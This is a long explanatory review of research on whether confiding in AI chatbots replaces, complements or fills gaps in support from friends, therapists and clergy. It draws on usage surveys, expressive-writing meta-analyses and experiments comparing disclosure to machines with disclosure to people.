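# Does confiding in AI replace or complement friends, therapists and clergy?

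## What is an AI confidant, and how many people have one?

An AI confidant is any AI system that a person tells about private troubles, whether or not its makers intended that use. A typical case is a man who has quarrelled with his brother and cannot sleep. At one in the morning he opens the chatbot he uses for work emails and types out what happened and why he is ashamed of what he said. Without the chatbot, he might have called a friend, waited for next week's therapy appointment, spoken to his pastor on Sunday, written in a diary, or told nobody.

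The chatbot in this case is a general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Other people confide in companion apps built for friendship, romance or role-play, such as Replika or Character.AI, or in programs made for mental health. General-purpose assistants seem to be the most common choice. In a poll of 2,000 people for the charity Mental Health UK, 66% of those who had used AI for mental health support had used a general-purpose chatbot, according to the STV News article *Around one in three people have turned to AI for mental health*.

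People disagree about how these conversations affect human care, which here means support from friends and family, therapists and other health professionals, and clergy.

### Substitution, complementarity and gap-filling

Substitution means that a person turns to human care less than they would have without the AI, as when the man talks to the chatbot instead of calling his friend. Complementarity means that a person turns to human care more, or gets more from it, because of the AI. For example, typing it all out might help the man find the words to raise the quarrel with his therapist when he would otherwise have kept quiet. If he would have told nobody, or only his diary, the conversation is gap-filling and doesn't replace a human listener. One conversation can have more than one of these effects. It might replace a late phone call to a friend and also lead the man to see his therapist.

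These cases differ in what the person would have done if the AI had not been available, but their transcripts could be identical. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied about 38,000 conversations in which people asked for advice about their own lives. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The company acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whom people would have asked instead. Some users told Claude that they had come because they could not reach or afford a professional. These are direct reports of what people would otherwise have done, but they come only from those who volunteered the information.

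Writers on the subject often use "substitute" more loosely. Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, uses "therapist substitute" and "confidant substitute" to describe the role an AI plays in someone's life. But an AI can play a therapist's role for someone who would never have seen a therapist, and then it isn't a substitute in the sense used here. *Why Some Seek AI, Others Seek Therapists* (2025), a study of people's intentions to seek help, concludes that students treated AI as a complement while a national sample of adults approached it as a substitute. Intentions are weaker evidence than a comparison with what people do when they have no AI to turn to.

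### The accounting

The effect on human contact comes down to a subtraction:

*Net change in human conversations = human conversations the AI led to − human conversations the AI took the place of*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group of people has 100 conversations with an AI confidant in a month. Without the AI, they would have had 40 of those conversations with a person and the other 60 with nobody. Suppose also that 20 of the 100 lead to a conversation with a person that would not otherwise have happened. The net change is 20 − 40 = −20, so the group has 20 fewer human conversations than it would have had without the AI. The 60 conversations that filled a gap affect this result only if they led to some of the 20 new ones. A delay doesn't change the count, as when someone tells a friend on Saturday what they would have told them on Friday.

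The people in this example may still be better off. Without the AI they would have confided 40 times, and with it they do so 120 times, 100 times in the AI and 20 times in a person. Suppose a talk with a person is worth 1 and a talk with the AI is worth *v*. If the worth of conversations can be added up at all, the group's total goes from 40 to 100*v* + 20, so the group gains if an AI talk is worth more than a fifth of a human one. The gain goes mostly to those who would have told nobody, while a person who talked to the AI instead of a friend loses if *v* is below 1.

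A clinic or parish that counts visits would see little of this. If the 40 lost conversations would have taken place there, and the 20 new ones do, its records show a drop of 20 visits but don't include the 60 conversations that people would not otherwise have had.

The total also may not show shifts between kinds of human care. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 of the 40 displaced talks would have been with friends and 10 with therapists, and that 5 of the 20 new ones are with friends and 15 with therapists. The net change is still −20, but people have 25 fewer such talks with friends and 5 more with therapists. Measuring these shifts requires a separate sum for friends and family, for therapists, and for clergy.

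### How many people confide in AI

RAND, an American research organisation, has twice surveyed people aged 12 to 21 in the United States about using AI for mental health advice. In February and March 2025, it asked 1,058 of them whether they had turned to generative AI for "advice or help" when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and 13.1% said they had (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*). In November 2025, it asked 1,009 whether they had ever asked an AI chatbot for advice about their mental health when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and 19.2% said they had, equivalent to about 8.2 million young people (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*).

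Use probably did rise, but by less than the six-point difference between the surveys. The second question added "stressed", which many teenagers would admit to more readily than the other states. The second sample was also older. After weighting, 12- to 14-year-olds, who confide in chatbots least, made up 20% of it, compared with 30% of the first. A rough calculation from the published age groups attributes about one point of the rise to this change in ages. The surveys were about nine months apart, not the full year given in RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026).

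How often people do it matters more. In the first survey, 65.5% of users sought such advice at least monthly, compared with 42.8% in the second. Combined with the share of young people who sought such advice at all, these figures imply that about 8.6% of all young people confided in a chatbot at least monthly in early 2025, and about 8.2% in late 2025. The growth seems to be almost entirely among people who do it less than monthly. Both surveys included few users (184 in the second survey's regression analysis), so the frequency figures could be off by several percentage points.

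In the second survey, McBain and colleagues also found that 63.3% of users had told nobody that they used a chatbot for mental health advice. Among all users, 28.0% had told a friend about their use and 16.4% had told a parent, teacher, physician or other trusted adult. Users who kept their chatbot use private may still have discussed the problem itself with someone. A girl who told her best friend all about a break-up, but never mentioned that she had also asked ChatGPT about it, belongs to the 63.3%. The figure therefore doesn't show how many of these conversations were gap-filling.

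The interpretation of two further comparisons depends on what young people would have done without chatbots. RAND compares its 19.2% figure for chatbot use with the 19.8% of young people who receive counselling from a mental health professional. McBain and colleagues caution that the measures are not equivalent, since a single question to a chatbot counts towards the first figure. They also found that young people who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months were more likely to have used a chatbot for advice. Of this group, 27.7% had done so, and their odds were 1.89 times those of other respondents after adjustment for age, sex, race and region. This pattern would appear whether chatbots sent people to doctors or troubled people simply tried every source of help.

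An Israeli study of 584 adults who use generative AI found that 29.3% had turned to it for emotional support or coping advice (Dorit Hadar Shoval and colleagues, *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*; reported in Gawel, 2026, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, Healio). Among those in severe distress, the share was 47.0%. The team recruited people aged 18 to 70 through an online panel in November 2025 and counted even a single conversation (NEWSru.co.il, 2026, *Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью*).

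Distress predicted use better than anything else the team measured. More surprisingly, at a given level of distress, people high in attachment avoidance (the tendency to keep an emotional distance from others) were less likely to seek support from AI. If that result holds up in other studies, it counts against the idea that AI confidants appeal mainly to people who avoid human closeness.

### The share of AI traffic that is personal

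The companies that run the assistants can count conversations instead of people, and their percentages are much smaller than those in the surveys. In 2025 Anthropic searched 4.5 million Claude conversations for what it called affective use and found it in 2.9% of them. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) describes affective use as personal exchanges that arise from emotional or psychological needs. In March and April 2026 the company looked for "personal guidance", meaning conversations in which people ask what they should do in their own lives, and put the share at roughly 6%.

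These figures cannot show that confiding doubled in a year, because the categories are different. Personal guidance includes questions about careers (26% of guidance conversations) and money (11%), but excludes conversations in which someone describes a bereavement and asks for nothing. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, or about 0.7% of all the conversations studied.

ChatGPT's figures depend just as much on the category. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play at 0.4%. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, based on the same research, classifies 11% of usage as "Expressing", which covers exploration and play as well as personal reflection. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, limits "Expressing" to messages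 in which the user seeks no information or action. If a woman asks ChatGPT whether to leave her husband, her message counts as "Asking" instead.

A large share of people can confide in AI even if only a small share of messages involve confiding. Someone who sends an assistant hundreds of messages a month about work and recipes, and a handful about a failing marriage, would count as a confider in a survey, but those few messages would be a tiny fraction of their logs. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is still nearly 48 million.

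### Why the estimates differ

Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, reviewed surveys from 2024 to April 2026 and found reports that ran from 3% to 70% of AI users. Their own pooled estimate is about 27%. Some of the surveys they collected show how wide the spread is even over a few months:

| Survey | When | Who answered | What counted | Share |
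|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental Health Research Canada | August 2025 | 4,666 Canadian adults | Mental health support | 10% |
| Bipartisan Policy Center | 10–15 December 2025 | 1,000 adults | Help with mental health or wellbeing | 15% |
| Mental Health UK | 27 October–7 November 2025 | 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over | Use for mental health | 37% |
| George Mason University | 5–8 December 2025 | 507 adults | Help with stress, anxiety or other mental health needs | 53.6% |
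| Kantar | April–May 2025 | Over 10,000 people in several countries | Emotional or wellbeing purposes | 54% |

The Bipartisan Policy Center and George Mason University polled nationally representative samples of adults within days of each other, yet one result was more than three times the other. Wording is one likely reason, since plenty of people who have asked a chatbot how to get through a stressful week would say yes to a question about "stress" and no to one about "mental health".

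The estimates also use different denominators. Hadar Shoval's 29.3% is a share of people who already use AI, whereas RAND's 19.2% is a share of all young people, whether or not they use it. Bodner and colleagues present their 27% as a share of AI users, but they pooled surveys that include some of whole populations, such as one by RAND, so the exact denominator is unclear. The denominator can also change when a figure is cited. Grohol writes that 48.7% of people with mental health concerns have used a language model for support. In Bodner and colleagues' table, the same result (rounded to 49%) is a share of a narrower group, the language-model users within a sample of 499 American adults with a mental health disorder.

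The estimates also seem to depend on how pollsters find their respondents. Bodner and colleagues calculated an average of 19% across the five surveys that verified who was answering and 35.8% across the fourteen that did not or did not report whether they had. They cite research suggesting that bots may produce 30–50% of the responses to unverified online surveys. One small study, in which 47% of 107 community members had used AI for therapy, raises even the 19% average. The other four verified surveys found between 5% and 16%, the highest being a poll of American adults by the health research organisation KFF in early 2026. However, *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health* reports 24% in a sample of American adults stratified by age, sex and race. For adults in a rich country, an estimate between 10% and 25% has better support than the "one in three" in headlines,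 and the share who confide in an AI every month is probably a good deal lower.

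## Does telling someone your troubles help, and why?

People who tell someone their troubles usually feel that it helped, and they tend to feel closer to the listener. But their distress often fades no faster than if they had said nothing. Psychologists learned much of this before chatbots could hold a conversation, partly by asking people to write about their troubles with no listener and partly by studying what changes when someone responds.

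### Writing with nobody to answer

In 1986 the American psychologists James Pennebaker and Sandra Beall had 46 college students write on several consecutive days. They randomly assigned each student to write about either a trauma or something neutral, such as plans for the day. Some of the trauma writers described only the facts, some only their feelings, and some both. Several weeks later, only those who had described both showed a drop in doctor visits for illness.

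Researchers now call this task expressive writing. Participants usually write for 15 to 20 minutes in each of three to five sessions. They explore their deepest thoughts and feelings about something that has affected their lives, ignore spelling and grammar, and keep going until the time is up. The control group writes for just as long about a dull subject, such as the room they are sitting in, so any difference between the groups should come from what they wrote rather than the attention they got. In early studies, people who did expressive writing had better immune function, fewer absences from work and higher grades. Unemployed engineers who wrote about losing their jobs found new ones faster. Other studies found no benefit, including one of widowed people who wrote about their loss.

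In 1998, the first meta-analysis of expressive writing pooled 13 studies and found an average benefit of nearly half a standard deviation, but the estimate shrank as more studies were added. *Experimental Disclosure and Its Moderators* (Frattaroli, 2006) combined 146 randomised studies, about half of them unpublished, with almost 11,000 participants. It found an average correlation of .075 between expressive writing and improvement, or about 0.15 SD. If half of all participants improved, that would mean 54 of every 100 expressive writers improved, compared with 46 of every 100 controls. For psychological health alone, the correlation was .056, or about 0.11 SD, which would mean 53 compared with 47.

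Newer meta-analyses are no more encouraging. Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling (2018), in *Effects of expressive writing on depressive symptoms*, pooled 39 trials in adults without a physical illness or post-traumatic stress disorder. Depressive symptoms were 0.09 standard deviations (SD) lower straight after the writing and 0.03 SD lower at the first follow-up, a difference indistinguishable from zero. *The delayed, durable effect of expressive writing on depression, anxiety and stress* (2023) covers 31 trials and reports a reduction of 0.12 SD that emerged only after a delay. The results differ in timing, perhaps because fewer trials in the first analysis measured symptoms immediately. The effects are similar in size, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, which most individuals would never notice.

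In Frattaroli's analysis, participants under greater stress benefited more from writing, though the added benefit was clear only for physical health. Effects were also larger when people wrote about recent events and when they wrote alone in a room (.085, compared with .034 with others present). Reinhold and colleagues, however, found no larger effect among people who started out more depressed. *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects* (Rude, Lantrip and colleagues, 2023) reports better results when the instructions encourage writers to accept their emotions and when writers engage with the task.

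Expressive writing had a correlation of .270 with a favourable opinion of the exercise, nearly five times its correlation with psychological health, so participants liked it far more than it helped them. Some of the benefit also seems to come from expecting one. In the few studies that led writers but not controls to expect a benefit, Frattaroli found a correlation of .240 with psychological health, compared with .045 in the other studies.

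*Comparative efficacy and acceptability of expressive writing treatments compared with psychotherapy* (Gerger, Werner and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 trials with trauma survivors and compared each treatment with a waiting list. Expressive writing reduced PTSD symptoms by 0.43 SD and neutral writing by 0.37 SD, so the emotional content accounts for perhaps 0.06 SD of the improvement. Psychotherapy reduced symptoms by 0.78 SD, and writing with extra therapist contact or individually tailored tasks reduced them by 0.81 SD. The result for enhanced writing is uncertain, because its advantage over plain expressive writing disappeared when the team excluded its comparisons with waiting lists, and every trial had some elevated risk of bias. Since even neutral writing outperformed a waiting list, testing a new kind of confidant against one is likely to make confiding look more helpful than it is.

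The psychologist Laura King, whom Frattaroli quotes, concluded that "no one really knows why" writing helps. Researchers first suspected that holding feelings back does damage and that letting them out repairs it. But women with a history of trauma also made fewer visits to the doctor after one team asked them to write about an invented trauma as if it were their own. Pennebaker had already found in his early studies that the people who gained most used more words such as "because" and "consider" as they went on, which suggests that they were making sense of what had happened. This explanation fits the 1986 result, in which writing about only the facts or only the feelings didn't help, but it fits the result with invented traumas less well.

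### Talking to someone who responds

Most people with a trouble talk about it rather than write about it. The Belgian psychologist Bernard Rimé calls this the social sharing of emotion, and has spent decades testing the popular belief that talking about an emotion makes it fade. He and his colleagues asked people how strongly they had felt at the time of an event, how much they had talked about it since, and how strongly they still felt when they recalled it. The emotion had not faded more for people who had talked more about the event.

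This could mean that people talk most about what is hardest to get over. Zech and Rimé (2005), in *Is talking about an emotional experience helpful?*, therefore assigned some people to talk about an upsetting experience and others to talk about something trivial or, in one experiment, not to talk at all. Talking about their own upsetting experience did not speed people's recovery, but they reported more benefit from the session than the controls did.

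A review by Rimé, Bouchat and colleagues (2019), *Intrapersonal, interpersonal and social outcomes of the social sharing of emotion*, attributes the gap to how the listener responds. Retelling a bad experience revives the feeling, and only seeing the event differently reduces its emotional impact. Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the myth of venting*, tested this by showing people a distressing film and then varying how a listener responded to them. Speakers felt better and closer to the listener after an empathic response, but the film upset them less only when the listener had helped them see it differently. However, this reframing also left speakers lonelier, while empathy made them less lonely. In ordinary life, listeners mostly offer comfort, partly because they tend to assume that speakers want it.

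People also feel closer after sharing troubles outside the laboratory. Rauers and Riediger (2022), in *Ease of Mind or Ties That Bind?*, prompted both partners in 100 cohabiting couples six times a day for 15 days to report recent hassles, their mood and how close they felt. Partners had told each other about 57% of the hassles by the next prompt. Men were in a slightly better mood after telling, women were in a slightly worse mood after listening, and all the effects on mood were small. Both men and women felt closer after either telling or listening, by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Habitual sharing also predicted gains in closeness two and a half years later, although only 72 couples came back and, because couples were not assigned to talk, the study can't show that sharing caused the gains.

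Some studies of memory seem to contradict Rimé's account. In *Controlling unwanted memories*, people told an unpleasant memory to a listener who gave spoken feedback. The memory lost some of its emotional intensity, and the effect was still there a week later. Telling the same story aloud in private had no such effect. The disagreement may be partly due to how feelings were measured. A good listener may add positive feeling to a memory without reducing the hurt, and on a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant, the memory would then look less painful. *Predicting the likelihood and amount of fading, fixed, flourishing, and flexible positive and negative affect of autobiographical memories* used separate scales and found that frequent retelling to others was associated with more positive feeling about a memory but no less negative feeling.

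### What a secret costs

People keep some troubles to themselves. The psychologist Michael Slepian and colleagues define secrecy as an intention to conceal information from one or more people, and they found that almost everyone they studied was keeping at least one secret. *Secretive and close?* adopts the same definition, under which a person has a secret even when nobody is asking about it. *Secret disclosure and social relationships in groups* summarises research which found that the intention to conceal alone can make the mind wander and lower well-being. People who hide things from a partner or friend also tend to feel less close to them and trust them less.

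The harm from a burdensome secret may not last. In *How Much Is It Weighing on You?*, people with more burdensome secrets reported worse well-being at the time, but the burden did not predict how much they were flourishing later. The survey may have temporarily lowered their well-being ratings by bringing the secret to mind.

Confiding gives someone who dwells on a secret a chance to make sense of it and hear another view, but it doesn't seem to remove the feeling. Rimé and Catrin Finkenauer compared emotional episodes that people had shared with ones they had kept secret, and found that both had about the same emotional impact by the time of the comparison. Writing studies provide only weak evidence that disclosing something for the first time has a special benefit. Studies that told participants to choose an undisclosed topic found a somewhat larger effect on psychological health than those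 that didn't (.092, compared with .042), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. One experiment that assigned people to write about either disclosed or undisclosed traumas found no difference.

Confiding in one person also doesn't remove most of the need to hide a secret. A woman who tells a friend about her affair still has to watch what she says to her husband.

### When talking keeps the trouble going

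Two teenagers who spend every evening going over the same break-up may become better friends but feel worse. Psychologists call this co-rumination. *Problem Talk in Adolescence* describes it as rehashing problems, speculating about them, encouraging each other to keep talking about them and dwelling on bad feelings. People who co-ruminate have closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety.

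In *Co‐Rumination as a Moderator Between Best‐Friend Support and Adolescent Psychological Distress*, co-rumination (dwelling on problems together) was associated with more depression, anxiety and stress (standardised coefficients of 0.17 to 0.19), while support from a best friend was associated with less (−0.12 to −0.20). The analysis controlled for earlier distress but measured co-rumination and later distress at the same time, so unhappy teenagers may have had more to discuss. The effects also vary considerably between teenagers. In *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms*, Van Zalk and Tillfors (2017) found that co-rumination with online friends protected the more socially anxious teenagers from some of the depression that tends to follow social anxiety.

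Rimé and colleagues describe a study of women that suggests talking itself does some of the harm. More than half were still talking about a distressing episode three and six months after first reporting it. How much they talked at one point predicted how much they talked at the next, more strongly as time passed (from .34 to .61). How far they had recovered predicted almost nothing. How people talk also seems to matter. Among girls, brooding together went with more depressive symptoms and reflecting together with fewer.

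### Three routes to benefit

Telling someone your troubles can help because you put the experience into words, because the response shows understanding, or because of what the listener does afterwards. These explanations lead to different predictions about confiding in an AI.

Putting an experience into words requires no listener, so confiding in a chatbot should provide this benefit in full. Frattaroli found no difference between handwriting, typing and speaking, although only 4% of the studies used speech. A man who writes to a chatbot about a quarrel with his brother should gain about as much as he would from a diary, which is a small amount on average. But writing two lines and then asking for advice is very different from writing for 15 minutes without interruption. A chatbot might improve on the diary by asking good questions, since studies that gave writers directed questions or examples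 found a larger effect on psychological health than studies that didn't (.094, compared with .011).

A response that shows understanding should help only if the person believes the understanding is real. *Support provision in a digitalized world* (Pauw, 2023) concludes that the effects of sharing depend on how responsive the listener is, whatever the channel, so text on a screen is no obstacle in itself. But much of the comfort in "that must have been awful" comes from the thought that someone understands how awful it was, and cares. A person who thinks a machine can neither understand nor care should get little comfort from the same words. Reframing should depend less on belief, because a fairer view of the brother's behaviour is useful whoever suggests it. Experiments with chatbot listeners can test both predictions.

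A chatbot should provide almost none of the help that a listener gives after the conversation. A friend who hears about someone's quarrel with a brother may ring the next day, bring dinner or talk to the brother, and this strengthens the friendship. A chatbot can recommend a doctor, as a good friend would, but it can't drive anyone to the appointment. It also doesn't tire of hearing the same problem repeatedly, which spares friends some distress but removes one of the usual limits on dwelling on the problem.

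The woman with the affair may feel calmer after an hour with a chatbot, but her husband and friends still know nothing more. Confiding in a chatbot could still help indirectly if people went on to tell another person what they had told it, which is called onward disclosure. Studies of expressive writing give little reason to expect this to happen unprompted. Across 12 studies, people who had written about their troubles were hardly more likely than controls to talk about the study or the topic afterwards (a correlation of .027, not statistically significant).

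## Do people tell machines more than they tell people?

People admit more embarrassing facts to a computer than to a human interviewer. In conversations about their lives and feelings, though, they tell a chatbot about as much as they tell a human stranger, or slightly less. Many say they feel safer with a machine but trust a person more. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers chose the listener, so it is much less clear what people do in daily life.

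### Admitting embarrassing facts

The oldest evidence comes from questionnaires. *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) pooled 39 experiments, published between 1969 and 1994, that asked people personal questions by computer and also on paper or face to face. People disclosed 0.33 SD more on a computer, or 0.21 SD more without six outlying studies. Compared with face-to-face interviews, the difference was 0.62 SD, which means that roughly 73% of people at a computer disclosed more than the average interviewee. Compared with paper forms, it was only 0.20 SD. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from removing the interviewer, which paper forms also do.

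The difference was larger for sensitive subjects, such as mental health, drug use and crime (0.35 SD), than for other subjects (0.16 SD). It was smaller in later studies. Weisband and Kiesler thought people might be growing wary as they learned more about computers, but the effect was no smaller among students, who presumably knew computers better, than among other adults.

*Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) compared answers given on a computer with answers given on paper, with no interviewer in either case. It combined 460 results from about 125,000 people. Reports of behaviour such as drug use were 1.19 times as common on a computer, so if 10% of people admit to something on paper, about 12% admit to it on a screen. Researchers usually treat the higher figure as more accurate, since people tend to under-report such behaviour.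 In some surveys, reported smoking rates are as much as nine percentage points below the rates found by biological tests.

*It's Only a Computer*, by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, reports a 2014 experiment with a machine that, unlike a questionnaire, responded to what people told it. The researchers recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for a spoken health interview with an animated woman on a screen. She asked about matters such as sleep, nodded, and said things like "I'm sorry to hear that". The researchers told some participants that she ran on artificial intelligence, and others that she was controlled by a person in another room who could see and hear them. Software actually ran some of the interviews and a human operator ran the others, regardless of what the participants had been told.

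People who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged and made less effort to look good. The paper reports a difference of 0.75 SD in fear of being judged, but its test statistic implies about 0.4. The difference in effort to look good was 0.37 SD. Whether a human was really operating the interviewer made no difference to either measure. One participant who knew about the observers said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

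These measures captured how people felt, not what they revealed. In a later summary, the same group reports that participants who believed the interviewer was automated also disclosed more personal details. But the analysis excluded more than a third of the people recruited, including those who answered incorrectly when asked who had controlled the interviewer. Such exclusions can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. The study also compared the automated interviewer with an unseen stranger listening in, rather than with a friend.

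Medical Xpress (2014) reported that the US Army helped fund the work and that post-traumatic stress was one intended use. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, then tried a similar virtual interviewer with 29 National Guard members just back from a year in Afghanistan. The soldiers reported more trauma symptoms to the interviewer than on either the official health form, which goes into their military records, or an anonymous version of it. But the interview always came after the anonymous form and used different wording, so a second chance to answer or the new wording may explain some of the difference. In a second, larger sample, the difference only approached statistical significance.

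### Opening up in conversation

People can admit to a symptom in one word, but describing a quarrel or a bereavement takes more, and how much they say may depend on whether they think a person or a machine is listening.

*Digital Confessions* (2024) describes an experiment in which 286 people talked with either a human or a chatbot, which showed either high or low empathy. People rated their disclosures to the chatbot and to the human as equally intimate. They feared judgment less from the chatbot but trusted the human more, and only how anonymous they felt directly affected intimacy. This result doesn't support the idea that people generally open up more to machines, though equally intimate disclosures may not bring equal relief.

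Two newer experiments changed only how the conversation partner was labelled. In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues, 2025), people talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as a chatbot and the other as a human. They disclosed more to the one introduced as a human and found it more comforting, but they expressed stronger feelings, both positive and negative, to the one they knew was a chatbot and rated it as friendlier.

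The study had only 22 participants, as Dolan (2025) points out in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost. The questions covered fairly neutral subjects such as work, health and personal goals. The team measured disclosure by counting words, but a long answer about work can reveal less than a short one about a marriage. Most participants also suspected that both partners were chatbots, so a human name and introduction may have encouraged them to talk even though they didn't believe the partner was human.

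*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test. Students exchanged answers to increasingly personal questions, such as what their most treasured memory was, with a partner they had never met. They didn't know that the partner's answers had been written in advance, some by other students and some by PaLM 2, a Google language model, playing fictional students. Among the 334 students compared by what they believed about their partner, those who thought it was an AI wrote 182 words on average, about 8% fewer than the 198 written by those who thought it was human. The share of words about themselves, their emotions and other people was almost identical in the two groups.

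Another comparison from the same project suggests that the AI's replies themselves did not hold people back. When all the students believed their partner was human, those who received answers written by AI used a slightly higher share of self-disclosing words than those who received answers written by people (34.8% compared with 33.3%). The difference was barely significant. Kleinert and colleagues think it arose because the AI's characters revealed more about themselves, which encouraged the students to do the same. A general-purpose assistant speaking as itself has no childhood or break-up to describe, so it may not have this effect.

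The older pattern therefore seems to hold for interviews about sensitive facts but not for getting to know someone. *Disclose with Care* (2026), a study of chatbots for sensitive interviews, still describes virtual agents as drawing more openness than human interviewers, because people see them as less judgmental. The experiments with labels suggest a small disadvantage for AI in more ordinary conversation, but PaLM 2 was already dated when Kleinert and colleagues published their results. Today's models converse far better, which might be enough to erase the 8% difference in length. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) cites research in which people disclosed more to language models that responded with empathy than to ones that kept to facts. *Tailored to you* (2026) likens a validating AI to an "opener", a psychologist's term for someone whose attentiveness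 gets others talking.

### Which listener people say they prefer

Lucas and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which people said they were more comfortable disclosing to an automated interviewer than to a human one. Some participants in the 2014 experiment volunteered a similar view, including one who explained that a human "would be judgmental".

But people can be comfortable with a listener and still prefer another. Kleinert and colleagues cite other research in which people preferred human partners to AI ones, particularly where emotions were involved. *Advantages of Virtual Agents over Clinical Psychologists during Comprehensive Mental Health Interviews* (Yokotani, Takagi and Wakashima, 2018) describes a study in which 55 Japanese students had one mental health interview with a virtual agent and another with an experienced psychologist. The students felt far better understood by the psychologist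 and trusted him far more. The agent was primitive by current standards, so the size of that difference is weak evidence of how a modern chatbot would compare.

People can hold both views at once because they want different things from a listener. They have less reason to fear being judged by a machine, but they also have less reason to talk to one if they want to be understood and doubt that it can understand. The man who quarrelled with his brother might find it easier to tell a chatbot exactly what he shouted, but he might tell only a friend how much he misses his brother.

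### Topic, anonymity and familiarity

If this explanation is right, people should be most willing to confide in machines about subjects they are ashamed of and least willing about those that are merely sad. Yokotani and colleagues found roughly this pattern. The students told the psychologist more than the virtual agent about past depression and social anxiety, and disclosed alcohol problems about equally to both. But four students with signs of an eating disorder told the agent more. One told the agent about binge eating more than twice a week, but told the psychologist it had happened once in six months.

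Four cases are very few, and the two interviews differed in other ways. The agent appeared female and the psychologist was male, which could matter when students were asked about periods or weight. The psychologist's interview was also longer and more detailed, so he had more chances to hear about depression.

The survey evidence loosely fits the same explanation. In Gnambs and Kaspar's analysis, the ratio of computer to paper reports was 1.29 for sexual behaviour. For a category that covered physical and sexual abuse and suicide plans or attempts, it was 1.07, which was not statistically distinguishable from no difference. These experiences are painful, but many people are also ashamed of them, so the contrast is not a clean test of the explanation.

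*Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics to a Human, a Robot* (2025) found no significant difference in the themes people talked about with a person, a small humanoid robot and a Google smart speaker. It draws on three experiments, with 26, 27 and 61 participants, in which each listener asked about areas of life such as finances, relationships and health. Because the questions largely determined what people talked about, the experiments were unlikely to detect any tendency to save shameful subjects for machines.

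The evidence that anonymity increases disclosure is stronger. Lucas and colleagues cite a study in which soldiers reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms on an anonymous form as on the official one. That effect is far larger than the effect of moving a questionnaire from paper to computer. Gnambs and Kaspar excluded surveys that identified respondents, because earlier research suggested that people disclose more on computers only when they are anonymous.

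A chatbot account is often less anonymous than it feels. It may be tied to a name and email address, and the company may store the conversations. Weisband and Kiesler warned in 1996 that computers could give people "an illusion of privacy", and that illusion may be part of why people confide in AI. If so, they might say less if they knew who could read their messages. For example, a man might not tell a chatbot about an affair if his wife used the same account.

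The effect of familiarity seems to depend on the kind of machine. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, cite research in which people's disclosures to chatbots became more personal over repeated sessions. Gratch and colleagues mention a study in which patients who used a text system made less effort to look good over time, while those who dealt with a virtual human made more. People may gradually come to see a machine with a face as someone to impress. Most experiments comparing machines with people lasted a single session, so they may underestimate how much someone tells a text chatbot they have used for months. They would also miss any growth in trust between two people. Laban told PsyPost that his earlier finding that people disclosed more to humans came from first meetings.

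### What people do in daily life

Outside the laboratory, people can choose to confide in a friend if they find machines cold or in a chatbot if they are ashamed. An experiment that assigns listeners at random averages over both kinds of people, which hides the effect of this choice. The group assigned a chatbot and the group assigned a person could disclose equally on average even if every participant would have told one listener much more than the other.

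The number of conversations also matters. If someone writes 8% less to a chatbot each time than they would to a person, as in the label experiment, but confides in it twice as often, they write 84% more to the chatbot in total. A chatbot is available at one in the morning and doesn't need a favour in return, so people could easily confide in it often enough to outweigh a small difference in length.

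Chat logs can show how personal people's messages to a chatbot are, but not whether they told another person the same things. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) used a language model to sort messages to companion chatbots into those with sensitive or emotionally vulnerable content, those that mention the user without such content, and those that don't mention the user at all. The model's labels matched human readers' labels 92% of the time on average.

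Surveys are not much more helpful, because young people who keep their chatbot use private may still have told someone about the problem. Rauers and Riediger came closer to what is needed in their study of couples, where they prompted people several times a day to report recent hassles. The same method could show which troubles people tell only to a chatbot, if researchers also asked each time whether people had told an AI.

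## Does confiding in a machine help as much as confiding in a person?

Over minutes or days, confiding in a machine seems to help about as much as confiding in a stranger. Knowing that the listener is a machine sometimes reduces the comfort and sometimes increases it, usually by less than half a standard deviation. Researchers have mostly compared machines with strangers, so they know much less about how a chatbot compares with a close friend.

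### The same listener under two names

Ho, Hancock and Miner ran an early test of this in 2018. They asked people to talk online either about a worry and how it made them feel, or about their schedule for the day. They told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person. Everyone actually talked to a person because, as Annabell Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, chatbots couldn't yet give good, specific replies to someone describing their feelings.

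People who talked about their feelings felt better, more optimistic and more understood afterwards than people who talked about their schedules. They also felt warmer towards their conversation partner. They benefited equally, and disclosed just as much, whether they believed that partner was a person or a machine.

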